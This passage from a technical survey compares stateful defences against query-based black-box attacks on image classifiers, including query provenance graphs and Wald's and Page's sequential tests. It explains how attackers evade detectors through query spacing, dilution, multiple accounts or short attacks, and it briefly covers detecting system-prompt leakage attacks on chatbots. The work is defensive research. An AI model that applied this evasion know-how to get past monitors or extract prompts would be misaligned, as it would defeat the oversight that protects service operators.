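With the gap of 2 from the earlier example, the estimate is less than half the true slope but has the right sign. NES uses only the sign, so the attacker would still step in the right direction, though at a distance of 4 they would step in the wrong one.

How far apart an attack can space its queries and still work depends on its design. Chen and colleagues widened the sampling range of label-only NES from 0.001 to 0.064, which raised the average distance between a picture and the 50 samples around it from 0.032 to 2.32. The attack remained reasonably successful. The Boundary attack, however, stopped converging when they made its steps large enough to avoid detection.

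The six researchers behind OARS also tried to describe the trade-off mathematically. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, began with a simplified detector that rounds every value to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all its rounded values match those of an earlier one. They assumed that each ordinary picture is scattered around its own whole-number point, and that the attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to every value. Their limit on the detection rate is

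$$\alpha_{det} \le 1 - \big(2 - 2\Phi(0.5/\beta)\big)^d\,(1-\alpha_{fp})$$

Here $\alpha_{fp}$ is the false positive rate, $d$ is the number of values in a picture, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The expression raised to the power $d$ is the chance that the noise moves a single value by more than 0.5, which is enough to move it from the middle of one rounding interval into the next.

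With one value and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector can catch at most about 95 per cent of queries when $\beta$ is 0.25, and 39 per cent when $\beta$ is 1. For whole pictures, the formula sets the limit far too high because it raises the chance that one value crosses into a new interval to the power $d$. This gives the probability that every value crosses, but a single crossing is enough to break the match. With 3,072 values and $\beta$ equal to 1, at least one value would almost certainly cross and the detector would miss nearly every query, yet the formula allows a detection rate of practically 100 per cent.

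Their second bound covers more realistic detectors. It assumes that the distance between two descriptions is always at least $K_L$ times and at most $K_U$ times the distance between the pictures. To keep false positives down, the defender can't set the similarity threshold too loosely, and the threshold in turn limits how much noise the detector can tolerate. Hooda and colleagues write the result with gamma functions, but it amounts to

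$$\alpha_{det} \le \Pr\left[\|\delta\|_2 \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}}\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's noise and $M$ is the average distance between two ordinary pictures. Since $K_U$ is at least as large as $K_L$, the bound restricts the defender only when the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. If the values of two unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures typically differ by 0.3, the pictures are about 17 apart in ℓ2 distance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a length of only about 2.8, so the bound would allow perfect detection. The assumption about $K_L$ is also hard to meet, because different pictures can share the same short hash.

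The measurements by Hooda and colleagues are more informative than either bound. They estimated false positive rates for Blacklight and PIHA from up to a million ordinary pictures per dataset, and detection rates from noisy copies of 100 pictures. At any given false positive rate, detection rates fell as noise increased. Both detectors did poorly on ImageNet once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01.

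For the attacker's side of the trade-off, they offer a third bound:

$$\Pr\big[(1-\epsilon)\|\nabla\| \le \|G\nabla\| \le (1+\epsilon)\|\nabla\|\big] \ \ge\ 1 - 2\exp\left(-k - \frac{1+\epsilon}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

Here $\nabla$ is the true gradient, $G$ holds the attacker's $k$ noise patterns, and $\epsilon$ is the error allowed. The right-hand side falls as $\beta$ grows, which Hooda and colleagues interpret as a worse estimate, but it never falls below $1 - 2e^{-k}$, which is already above 99.99 per cent with ten patterns. The inequality also fails when the noise is small. With 50 patterns and a $\beta$ of 0.001, $\|G\nabla\|$ is typically about 0.7 per cent of $\|\nabla\|$, far outside the stated range unless $\epsilon$ is almost 1. The bound also omits the curvature of the score, which makes distant test points misleading.

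The experiment is again better evidence than the theorem. Hooda and colleagues estimated gradients with different amounts of noise, followed each one, and found that gradients from wider noise raised the classifier's loss less. The loss grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Wider spacing therefore slows the attacker's progress, but the results of Feng and colleagues show that attackers can often tolerate this. On CIFAR-10, NES with OARS needed about 1.7 times as many queries as it did without a defence and almost always succeeded.

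HopSkipJump with OARS needed more queries on ImageNet, averaging 27,620 when it succeeded, and it succeeded on only half of the pictures. But an attacker can choose another method. On the same dataset, NES succeeded 100 per cent of the time when the service returned scores. When the service returned only labels and any wrong answer would do, SurFree succeeded 93 per cent of the time with about 1,000 queries. Spacing offered real protection mainly when the service returned only labels and the attacker needed one particular wrong label. Even then, QEBA succeeded 93 per cent of the time on CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs of similar size.

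SurFree loses less because it searches at random. In the $\sin x$ example, an attacker at 0 can try the point 2, see that the score has risen from 0 to 0.91, and stay there, so the poor slope estimate at that distance doesn't matter. Against PIHA on ImageNet, SurFree succeeded on every picture only by replacing refused queries, while HopSkipJump and QEBA failed on all of them. Random search alone does not guarantee success. Square without measured spacing failed completely against Blacklight, probably because changing one small square leaves most of the picture's segments, and therefore most of its hashes, unchanged.

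## Why many weak signals can add up to a strong one

Attackers who space their queries widely can get each one past a per-query rule, but the queries may still be slightly more alike than an honest user's. Statistical theory shows when a defender can use this difference, regardless of how the detector is designed.

Suppose a detector scores each query by its similarity to earlier ones. Scores for ordinary queries follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 1. Scores for attack queries have the same standard deviation but an average of 0.3. Assume for now that the scores are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another.

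### The largest score and the sum

A per-query rule with a threshold of 3 flags 0.135 per cent of ordinary queries and 0.35 per cent of attack queries. Over 400 queries, an attacker has a 75 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm, but an honest user has a 42 per cent chance, so an alarm is poor evidence of an attack.

The defender can add up the scores instead. After $n$ attack queries the sum averages $0.3n$. The random ups and downs partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Dividing one by the other gives the average standardised sum for an attacker:

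$$\frac{0.3\,n}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.3\sqrt{n}$$

This is 3 after 100 queries and 6 after 400. For an honest user it averages 0, however many queries they send.

For a fair comparison, both rules must have the same false alarm rate over the whole history. To flag only 0.135 per cent of honest users who send 400 queries, a rule based on the largest score needs a threshold of about 4.5, while a rule based on the standardised sum can keep its threshold at 3.

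| Queries sent | Average standardised sum, attacker | Attackers caught by the sum | Attackers caught by the largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.44% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 50% | 0.49% |
| 400 | 6.0 | 99.9% | 0.53% |

More queries barely help the largest-score rule, because honest users also produce higher maximums as they send more.

Counting moderately high scores works nearly as well as adding all the scores. About 63 of 400 ordinary queries score above 1, compared with 97 of 400 attack queries, a gap of 4.6 standard deviations of the ordinary count. Counting only scores above 3 shrinks the gap to 1.2 standard deviations, because a strict per-query threshold discards the unremarkable scores that hold most of the evidence.

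### What staying hidden requires

An attacker facing a per-query rule can find a safe spacing once and use it for the whole attack, as OARS does. If the detector instead sums the signal over all queries, the safe level falls as the attack gets longer. To hold the standardised sum at 1 over $n$ queries, the attacker must keep the average shift at $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for an attack of 100 queries and 0.01 for one of 10,000.

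*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves a similar limit for attacks that can go on indefinitely. The attacker knows $\gamma$, the average number of observations between the detector's false alarms, and counts as hidden if detection takes about as long as a false alarm would. With normally distributed scores, an attacker who shifts the average stays hidden only if the shift shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ as $\gamma$ grows. The total shift the attacker can build up before detection then grows only as $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

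Hidden communication has a limit of the same form. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) showed that a sender who hides a message in background noise can get only about $\sqrt{n}$ bits through in $n$ uses of the channel.

These results constrain only the signal in the defender's score. If an attacker can search while keeping the average score at exactly 0, the sum stays at 0 too. The argument therefore requires that queries useful to the attacker also tend to raise the score. For black-box attacks, the evidence for this link comes from experiments with known attacks.

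### Weighing the evidence after each query

A threshold of 3 on the standardised sum gives the stated false alarm rate only if the defender checks once, after a number of queries fixed in advance. Checking after every query creates many more chances for a false alarm, and if the checking never stops, every honest user is eventually flagged. Sequential tests control the false alarm rate even when the defender checks after every query.

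They start from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a score under an attack divided by its probability in ordinary use. Taking the natural logarithm lets the defender add evidence instead of multiplying it. For a score $x$ in the example, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = 0.3x - 0.045$$

where $p_1$ is the distribution of attack scores and $p_0$ that of ordinary scores. A score of 3 contributes 0.855, which means that it is only 2.4 times as likely under an attack. A score of 0 counts slightly against an attack. The average attack query contributes 0.045, and the average ordinary query takes away the same amount. The average contribution under an attack is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $D$.

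In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) built a test on this running total. The defender updates the total after each query, raises an alarm if it reaches an upper limit, clears the user if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next query. An upper limit of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below $\alpha$. Any query sequence that reaches this limit is at least $1/\alpha$ times as probable under an attack as in ordinary use. Those sequences have a total probability of at most 1 under an attack, so their total probability in ordinary use is at most $\alpha$.

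The expected length of a detected attack follows by division:

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

For $\alpha = 0.0001$ the limit is 9.2, and an attacker with $D = 0.045$ per query reaches it after about 205 queries on average. With normal scores, $D$ is half the square of the shift, so an attacker who halves the shift from 0.3 to 0.15 can send about 820 queries on average before reaching the limit.

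A test that uses a fixed number of queries would need about 615 to achieve the same false alarm rate and miss only 0.01 per cent of attacks. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's. In many cases, Wald's test needs on average no more than half as many observations as a fixed-length test, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*.

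Wald's test suits a user who is either an attacker or honest from the start. An attacker can also behave well for a while first. If the defender never clears anyone and simply keeps the running total, 1,000 ordinary queries bring it down to about −45, and the attacker can then send about 1,200 attack queries before the alarm. The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, removes this credit by never letting the total fall below zero:

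$$W_n = \max\left(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right)$$

The defender raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a limit $h$. Ramtin and colleagues give approximate formulas for the alarm's performance and prove that the formulas become exact as the shift shrinks. With $h = 9.2$, the formulas predict that the alarm detects an attack roughly 180 queries after it begins, and that an honest user would send more than 200,000 queries between false alarms.

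*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that when false alarms are rare, no test can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than $\ln\gamma / D$, and that Page's test comes close to this limit.

The small downward drift in ordinary use keeps false alarms rare. *SafeDream* (2026) applies Page's test to the risk scores of successive turns in a chatbot conversation, but subtracts only the average score for harmless conversations, which leaves no drift. This may do little harm in a conversation of a dozen turns. But in the example, removing the drift of 0.045 would cut the average time between false alarms to about 1,000 queries.

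Both tests also require the defender to guess how strong the attack signal will be. If the defender assumes a shift of 0.3 and the true shift is 0.1, the average query contributes $0.3 \times 0.1 - 0.045 = -0.015$. The total then tends to drift down during the attack, as it does for any true shift below 0.15. With the limit at 9.2, Wald's test would catch at most about 5 per cent of these attackers. Page's test would catch them after about 3,500 queries on average, compared with about 1,200 if the defender had assumed the right shift and kept the same false alarm rate. The defender can instead run the test for many possible strengths and average the likelihood ratios. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) does this for safety failures by robots and AI agents, giving equal weight to each of a grid of possible failure rates. The same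 $1/\alpha$ rule holds for the average, but detection is somewhat slower.

### Port scans: the same idea in 2004

Network security researchers faced a similar problem with port scans before black-box attacks on classifiers became a concern. In a port scan, an attacker tries many addresses on a network to find a server worth breaking into. A single failed connection is normal, since honest users also follow dead links. But the attacker fails far more often because they don't know which addresses are in use.

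Jung, Paxson and colleagues applied Wald's test to these failures in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004). They assumed that 80 per cent of an honest host's first connections to new addresses succeed, and 20 per cent of a scanner's do. Each failure therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and each success divides it by 4. For a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 99 per cent, the test flags a host when the ratio reaches 99. Three failures in a row give 64 and a fourth gives 256, so flagging a scanner takes at least four attempts. The theoretical average is 5.4.

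They tested the method on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories. The table gives the results for the larger network, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Bro and Snort were existing detectors that counted addresses. Bro flagged a host after 20 addresses, and Snort after 5 within a minute.

| Detector | Known scanners caught, of 121 | Average addresses tried before detection | Suspected scanners caught, of 692 | Harmless hosts flagged, of 2,811 |
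|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 121 | 4.0 | 659 | 30 |
| Bro | 121 | 21.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Snort | 63 | 16.8 | 28 | 57 |

Bro had flagged the known scanners itself, so its perfect score on them is not evidence of its accuracy. The suspected scanners are weak evidence for the sequential test. Jung and colleagues classed a host as suspect if at least 80 per cent of its connections failed, but their test also measures failed connections, and they admit that the argument is nearly circular. The evidence for the gain in speed is more solid, because the sequential test caught every scanner that Bro did with about a fifth of the connection attempts. Nearly all of its false alarms were web crawlers and proxies, which behave much like scanners.

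Port scans are a favourable case. Each attempt supplies an average of 0.83 units of evidence, about 18 times as much as a query in the running example. The signal is also hard to remove, because a scanner fails for lack of the information it is looking for. Honest users' failure rates can change, though. Alsaleh and van Oorschot, in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that many networks now add and drop hosts and services, so an address that worked yesterday may fail today.

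### When a user's scores are related to each other

The $\sqrt{n}$ growth depends on random variation cancelling out, and it may not cancel within one user's history. A shop that photographs every shoe against the same white background will score a little above average on nearly every query. Suppose habits like this give any two scores from the same user a correlation of 0.05, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average standardised sum for an attacker is then

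$$\frac{0.3\,n}{\sqrt{n + 0.05\,n(n-1)}} \ \longrightarrow\ \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.05}} \approx 1.3$$

It reaches 1.23 after 100 queries and 1.31 after 400, then hardly changes. With a threshold of 3, the defender would catch at most about 5 per cent of attackers, however long they continued. Even with a very precise estimate of a user's average score from a long history, the defender can't tell whether a high average comes from an attack or from photographs of shoes.

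A defender who overlooks the correlation and keeps dividing the sum by $\sqrt{n}$ flags too many honest users. Honest users' totals spread far more widely than the defender expects, and about 26 per cent of those who send 400 queries cross the threshold of 3.

Wald's limit on false alarms still holds for related observations, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes, provided that the defender calculates the likelihood ratio correctly, but the formula for the number of observations no longer applies. In the shoe example, the correct ratio gives an average total of at most 0.9 units of evidence over the whole attack, while an alarm requires 9.2, so the defender gets few false alarms but also few detections.

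*Limits of Statistical Assurance* likewise controls false alarms without assuming independence, but it requires the chance of a failure in normal operation to stay below a stated rate at every step, whatever happened before. The shoe shop would not meet the equivalent condition for similarity scores because, given its past scores, the next one is likely to be high.

Correlation matters less if it fades quickly. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the sum still grows as $\sqrt{n}$, and the defender needs about three times as many queries as with independent scores. If the correlation comes from a user's lasting habits, the defender can compare the user with their own past behaviour, which removes the personal average. This doesn't work for a new account that starts attacking with its first query.

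### Diluted attacks and short ones

An attacker can also weaken the sum by mixing in harmless queries. Lee and colleagues include this in their threat model, along with attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. If only one query in ten belongs to the attack, the average shift falls from 0.3 to 0.03. The standardised sum then reaches 3 after 10,000 queries instead of 100, and 1,000 of those 10,000 belong to the attack.

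This protection gets expensive in long attacks. If each attack query has a shift of 0.3, an attacker who sends $m$ of them needs $0.09m^2$ queries in total to keep the standardised sum at 1. NES with OARS averaged 1,540 queries against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. With that shift, hiding them would take about 213,000 queries in total, and the bill would rise from about $2 to between $210 and $320 at the prices Feng and colleagues cite.

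Page's test is easier to dilute if the defender has tuned it to a pure attack. Each harmless query then lowers the score by an average of 0.045, the same amount that an attack query raises it, so alternating the two removes the upward drift. Jung and colleagues describe the same weakness in their port-scan test, where a scanner that alternates failed connections with connections to servers it knows are working never reaches either limit. A defender can reduce the effect by adding up scores only within groups of similar queries, which leaves out unrelated harmless pictures.

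A short attack can escape detection without disguising its queries, because it ends before the weak signals add up. The median Square attack on ResNet-50 took 11 queries, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations per query gives an average standardised sum of only 1.0 after 11 queries. Each query would have to score about 1.3 standard deviations above normal for Wald's test to catch an attack that short at $\alpha = 0.0001$. SurFree with OARS, which took 145 queries on CIFAR-10, would also usually finish before the 205 queries that the test needs in the example.

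Port-scan detection has the same limitation. The Berkeley data included 74,383 hosts that tried ports commonly used in attacks on Windows computers and databases. About 61,000 of them tried fewer than four addresses that day, too few for the test to reach a decision, and Jung and colleagues left them out of the evaluation.

### A few strong signals among many ordinary ones

Adding scores works best when the signal is spread over many queries. Some attacks may look ordinary on most queries and stand out on only a few, for example when a binary search ends with two pictures very close together. Suppose that 4 of an attacker's 400 queries score 5 standard deviations above normal on average, and the other 396 are indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The average standardised sum is $20/\sqrt{400} = 1$, so a threshold of 3 catches about 2 per cent of such attackers. The largest-score rule, with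 a threshold of 4.5, catches 99 per cent.

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) shows where each approach stops working as the number of scores $n$ becomes very large, for signals too weak to stand out individually from the highest ordinary scores. Fisher's method, a standard way of adding up evidence from many tests, fails if the number of raised scores grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. Using the largest score does as well as any method if that number grows no faster than $n^{1/4}$, but falls short of the best possible between the two rates. For a million scores, these rates correspond to about 1,000 and 32 raised scores.

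Donoho and Jin's own method, higher criticism, works in both ranges without knowing how many scores are raised or by how much. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told students about a young psychologist proud of finding 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism compares the number of scores above a threshold with the number expected by chance, repeats this at many thresholds, and uses the largest standardised excess. Donoho and Jin warn that the method may need enormous samples close to the theoretical limit. A defender with a few hundred queries per user could instead run a sum and a largest-score rule side by side and split the false alarm allowance between them.

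### Testing many users at once

At a false alarm rate of 0.0001 per user, a service that tests a million honest users would wrongly flag about 100 of them. To bring the expected number down to one, the defender has to set $\alpha$ at one in a million. The formula $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ then gives about 307 queries to detect an attack instead of 205. Because the formula takes the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, every tenfold increase in users requires only about 51 more queries. Even so, most alarms will be false if attackers are rare enough.

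The extra queries matter most for attacks near the detection limit. If each service allows one false accusation, a service with ten thousand users would usually detect an attack of 250 queries, while a service with a million users would usually miss it.

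## Linking queries in a graph and adding up their similarities

Query provenance analysis groups queries that were probably derived from one another and adds up the similarities within each group, so that unrelated harmless queries don't dilute the sum. Li and colleagues designed it to withstand OARS and presented it at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

The word "provenance" comes from the study of computer break-ins, where analysts link each file and process in a system's logs to the one it came from. Li and colleagues apply the idea to pictures. An attacker makes most queries by altering an earlier one, so the closest match in the history is probably the picture the attacker altered.

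They considered and rejected two better-known techniques. Clustering algorithms, which group items by distance, tend to make mistakes when the data are noisy. Neural networks that read a sequence one item at a time can miss an attack spread over a long period.

### Building the graph

A graph is a set of points joined by links, and here each point is a query. When a new query arrives, the detector extracts its features and finds the most similar stored query. It links the two only if their similarity, the share of hash values the two pictures have in common, is above a low minimum. This similarity becomes the link's weight.

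Queries linked directly or through other queries form one connected graph, and a history usually contains many separate graphs. Queries from all users go into one history, so switching accounts does not break up an attacker's graph.

To set the floor, the defender first loads about 1,000 ordinary pictures as separate points, then takes the 90th percentile of the similarities among them. This floor is far more permissive than the threshold of a closest-match detector, which would be useless if it flagged even close to 10% of ordinary queries.

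The 1,000 pictures also help keep chance links from building up in one graph. If a new ordinary picture resembles something by chance, the match is often one of these pictures, so the links are scattered over many small graphs. Li and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the queries in one sequence of ordinary queries had no links.

Attack queries form large graphs. To estimate a gradient, an attacker sends noisy copies of a picture. These copies are usually closer to that picture than to each other, so if the attacker has also sent the picture itself, they tend to link to it and form a star. The attacker then takes a step, and the new picture becomes the centre of another star. Li and colleagues call this pattern "spread and advance".

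Each new query adds at most one link, so a graph of 16 queries has exactly 15 links out of 120 possible pairs. This keeps storage small and limits chance connections. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same design to chatbot prompts. Linking each prompt to three earlier ones instead of one raised the false positive rate on one set of ordinary prompts from 3.4 to 16.4 per cent.

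### Why a sum and not an average

The anomaly score of a connected graph $C$ is the sum of its link weights:

$$\text{score}(C) = \sum_{e \in C} w_e$$

where $w_e$ is the weight of link $e$. Suppose an attacker has sent 16 queries, and each one after the first shares 30 per cent of its hashes with its closest predecessor. The 15 links of 0.3 add up to 4.5. Two ordinary pictures that happen to share 60 per cent of their hashes form a graph with one link and a score of 0.6.

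An average would make the ordinary pair look twice as suspicious as the attack, because the pair's only link is twice as strong as the attack's average link. The sum gives the attack a score 7.5 times as high as the pair's. Li and colleagues chose the sum because OARS lowers the similarity between queries but still has to send many of them.

The score equals the number of links multiplied by their average weight. If the attacker halves the average similarity from 0.3 to 0.15, the score reaches 4.5 after 30 links instead of 15. This twofold gain is smaller than the fourfold gain in the earlier example with normally distributed scores, because the floor removes most ordinary queries from the sums and ordinary graphs grow slowly.

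An attacker gains far more by keeping each query's similarity to earlier ones below the floor, because such queries add nothing to any graph. The floor is therefore also a per-query threshold, but it is much harder to evade than PIHA's, because the attacker has to make each query about as different from all the earlier ones as unrelated pictures are from each other and still learn something from the answers.

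The score never goes down, unlike the total in Page's test, so a graph of pictures from honest users, such as camera frames, keeps growing as long as similar pictures arrive. The detector therefore needs further checks before it raises an alarm.

### Finding the graph that stands out

What counts as a high score depends on how many queries a service receives and how alike they are. Li and colleagues therefore compare the scores with each other, using Grubbs's test, a standard method for deciding whether the largest value in a set is an outlier. The test declares an outlier when

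$$\frac{Y_{\max} - \bar{Y}}{s} \;>\; \frac{N-1}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{\frac{t^2}{N-2+t^2}}$$

Here $Y_{\max}$ is the largest of $N$ scores, $\bar{Y}$ is their mean, and $s$ is their standard deviation. $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution with $N-2$ degrees of freedom, at a significance level of $\alpha/N$. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.01. Their paper prints the inequality backwards, which would flag the largest score only when it did not stand out. The correct rule is in *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook.

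Suppose 19 of 20 graphs are ordinary, with an average score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the attacker's graph scores 4.5. The left-hand side is then 4.1 and the right-hand side is 2.9, so the test flags the attacker's graph. The detector removes that graph and repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

In this example, the attacker's graph would already be an outlier after six queries, joined by five links of 0.3 each. The detector would not flag it yet, because it evaluates only graphs with more than 15 queries.

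Repeating the test can still miss outliers. NIST's *Grubbs Test*, the manual page for a statistics program, warns that several outliers can hide each other, an effect called masking. Large scores raise the mean and the standard deviation, so each one looks less unusual. If three attacks reach the same score at the same time and the other 17 graphs score zero, the left-hand side is only 2.3, so the test stops immediately and flags nothing.

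Masking is less of a problem if the defender also includes the zero scores of unlinked queries. With 1,000 scores, equally large attack graphs would hide each other only if there were at least 53 of them. But Grubbs's test assumes that scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and a set of mostly zeros doesn't. If ten ordinary pairs had scores of 0.6 and the other 990 were zero, the test would call all ten pairs outliers. The minimum graph size would then have to screen them out.

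Evidence from chatbots suggests that this kind of detector can still work when attacks are mixed. Nayan and colleagues put equal shares of four attacks into one stream of conversations, and their version of the detector still caught at least 98 per cent of the malicious prompts, with a false positive rate of at most 3.4 per cent.

### Checking the shape

A high score shows that many similar queries have arrived, but not whether they came from an attack. Li and colleagues pass each outlier to a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input. Its first three layers combine information from neighbouring points, and a fourth classifies the outlier as "attack" or "ordinary".

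Standard networks of this type are designed for information attached to the points, but here the similarities are attached to the links. Li and colleagues therefore convert each graph to a line graph. Every link becomes a point that carries the link's weight, and two points are joined if their original links shared a query.

For example, four links of 0.3 give a score of 1.2 whether they form a chain or a star. In a chain, each link touches only the links next to it, so the line graph is another chain, with three connections. In a star, all four links meet at the central query, so every point in the line graph is joined to every other, with six connections. The network can learn from this difference.

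Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset on ordinary queries and five sequences from each attack algorithm, so the training data included the same kinds of attack that the network later had to detect. The results show that the network can recognise new runs of these attacks, but they are weaker evidence that it can recognise attacks with a different shape.

The detector refuses any query that links to a flagged graph, so an attacker can't restore access by making the next query slightly less similar if it still links to the graph. The detector will also refuse an honest user's picture if it links to that graph by chance.

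The detector saves time by keeping only the 20 highest-scoring graphs in memory and moving the others to disk, so it compares new queries with far fewer stored ones. Li and colleagues measured its throughput at 2.25 times that of PIHA and 7.67 times that of Blacklight. It added about 2 milliseconds per query on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. An attack graph could be moved to disk before it has grown enough to stand out, so the system can reconnect stored graphs to newer queries later.

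### One attack, query by query

The most direct evidence for using a sum comes from a comparison of three detectors on ImageNet against one attack, NES with OARS. The attack succeeded against Blacklight after 3,075 queries and against PIHA after 2,839. Blacklight let through 97.4 per cent of the queries, and PIHA let through 98.7 per cent.

Against query provenance analysis, the attack failed after 614 attempts because it could not find a usable direction. Li and colleagues also recorded each query's similarity to its closest match. All of these similarities stayed below the threshold for individual queries, so a closest-match rule with that threshold would not have flagged any of the queries. But the graph's score rose as the attack continued, and the detector caught it.

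Li and colleagues also plotted scores over the first 500 queries for one run of each of six attacks with OARS. The scores climbed in all six runs, while those of ordinary queries were orders of magnitude smaller. The runs cover only a few pictures, but they make it less likely that the NES result was due to chance.

OARS probably failed because an attacker can learn little about spacing from the new detector's refusals. The first 15 queries get answers at almost any spacing. Once the detector has flagged the graph, it refuses queries at every spacing that still produces a link. The refusals then depend mostly on what the attacker has already sent, so searching for the smallest safe spacing finds nothing useful.

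### Results across attacks and datasets

Li and colleagues tested the six attacks with OARS on four datasets, using 100 pictures for each combination. On average, attacks succeeded 4.08 per cent of the time against query provenance analysis (QPA), compared with 77.63 per cent against Blacklight and 87.72 per cent against PIHA. The table compares PIHA with QPA on the three colour datasets.

| Attack with OARS | CIFAR-10: PIHA | CIFAR-10: QPA | ImageNet: PIHA | ImageNet: QPA | CelebA-HQ: PIHA | CelebA-HQ: QPA |
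|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 83% | 0% | 92% | 0% | 97% | 8% |
| Square | 99% | 20% | 87% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 76% | 5% | 91% | 0% | 90% | 3% |
| QEBA | 95% | 18% | 96% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| SurFree | 67% | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Boundary | 90% | 0% | 46% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

Both detectors use PIHA's features on these datasets, so this comparison is nearly a controlled experiment. The improvement must come from how the detector uses the similarities, rather than from better image features.

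PIHA's features do not suit the greyscale pictures in MNIST, the fourth dataset, so Li and colleagues used Blacklight's features there. That makes Blacklight the right comparison. OARS attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Blacklight and about 5 per cent against query provenance analysis. The gain therefore appears with two different feature extractors.

The Blacklight results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet match those of Feng and colleagues to the percentage point for all six attacks. Li and colleagues probably reused the earlier figures, so the detectors may have been tested on different pictures. With 100 pictures per combination, that could explain a difference of a few percentage points, but not a difference of 80.

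Query blinding did even worse than OARS, succeeding 0.29 per cent of the time. It succeeded about 8 per cent of the time against each of the older detectors, mostly because those detectors often failed in a few cases. On CelebA-HQ, for example, the Boundary attack with blinding succeeded against Blacklight on 96 per cent of pictures and against PIHA on 54 per cent.

A separate test measured detection of standard attacks in a stream where 99 per cent of the queries were ordinary. Query provenance analysis raised its first alarm after 20.2 queries on average across the four datasets, with a reported false positive rate of 0.04 per cent. The table gives averages for the three colour datasets.

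| Detector | Hit rate | False positive rate | Average queries to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 67% | 0.08% | 5.4 |
| PIHA | 77% | 0.17% | 5.0 |
| QPA | 96% | 0.04% | 20.1 |

The largest gains were against attacks whose queries are less alike. PIHA flagged 6 per cent of SurFree's queries on ImageNet, while query provenance analysis flagged 99 per cent with the same features. Some of this gain comes from refusing every query that links to a flagged graph, since even a weak link is then enough to identify a query as part of the attack.

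The new detector did worse than PIHA in some cases. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 76 per cent of QEBA's queries, while PIHA flagged 97 per cent. It also took about four times as long as PIHA to raise its first alarm. Most of this delay comes from the detector having to wait until a graph has 16 queries before judging it. On ImageNet, it caught every attack after an average of 18 or 19 queries. The exception was SurFree on CIFAR-10, which sent an average of 45 queries before the first alarm, more than a quarter of the number it needs against an undefended model.

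The false positive rate depends on the ordinary pictures in the test. When 84 per cent of ordinary queries have no similar picture in the history, few graphs of ordinary queries grow large enough to be judged. If a service received bursts of similar pictures, the later stages would have many more of these graphs to judge.

### Removing one part at a time

Li and colleagues tested the detector against HopSkipJump without the floor and then without the neural network, running each version 100 times. In this test, the full detector's hit rate and precision (the share of flagged queries that belong to an attack) were both about 98 per cent.

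| Dataset | No floor: precision | No floor: hit rate | No floor: false positives | No network: precision | No network: hit rate | No network: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 24% | 0.75% | 24% | 86% | 4.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 79% | 1.79% | 9% | 60% | 9.26% |
| ImageNet | failed | failed | failed | 39% | 97% | 3.19% |
| CelebA-HQ | 31% | 65% | 1.38% | 77% | 99% | 3.98% |

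Without the minimum similarity threshold, every query links to another, however weak the resemblance. Ordinary images then join attack graphs, and ordinary graphs grow large enough to hide the attack. On ImageNet, detection failed completely without the threshold. Adding up weak similarities therefore works only if the detector first removes those no stronger than chance.

Without the neural network, the average false positive rate rose to 5.29 per cent of ordinary queries. The outlier test finds large graphs but doesn't separate the harmless ones from the rest. Nayan and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in chatbot conversations, where adding a network cut false positives from 6.7 to 3.2 per cent on one dataset.

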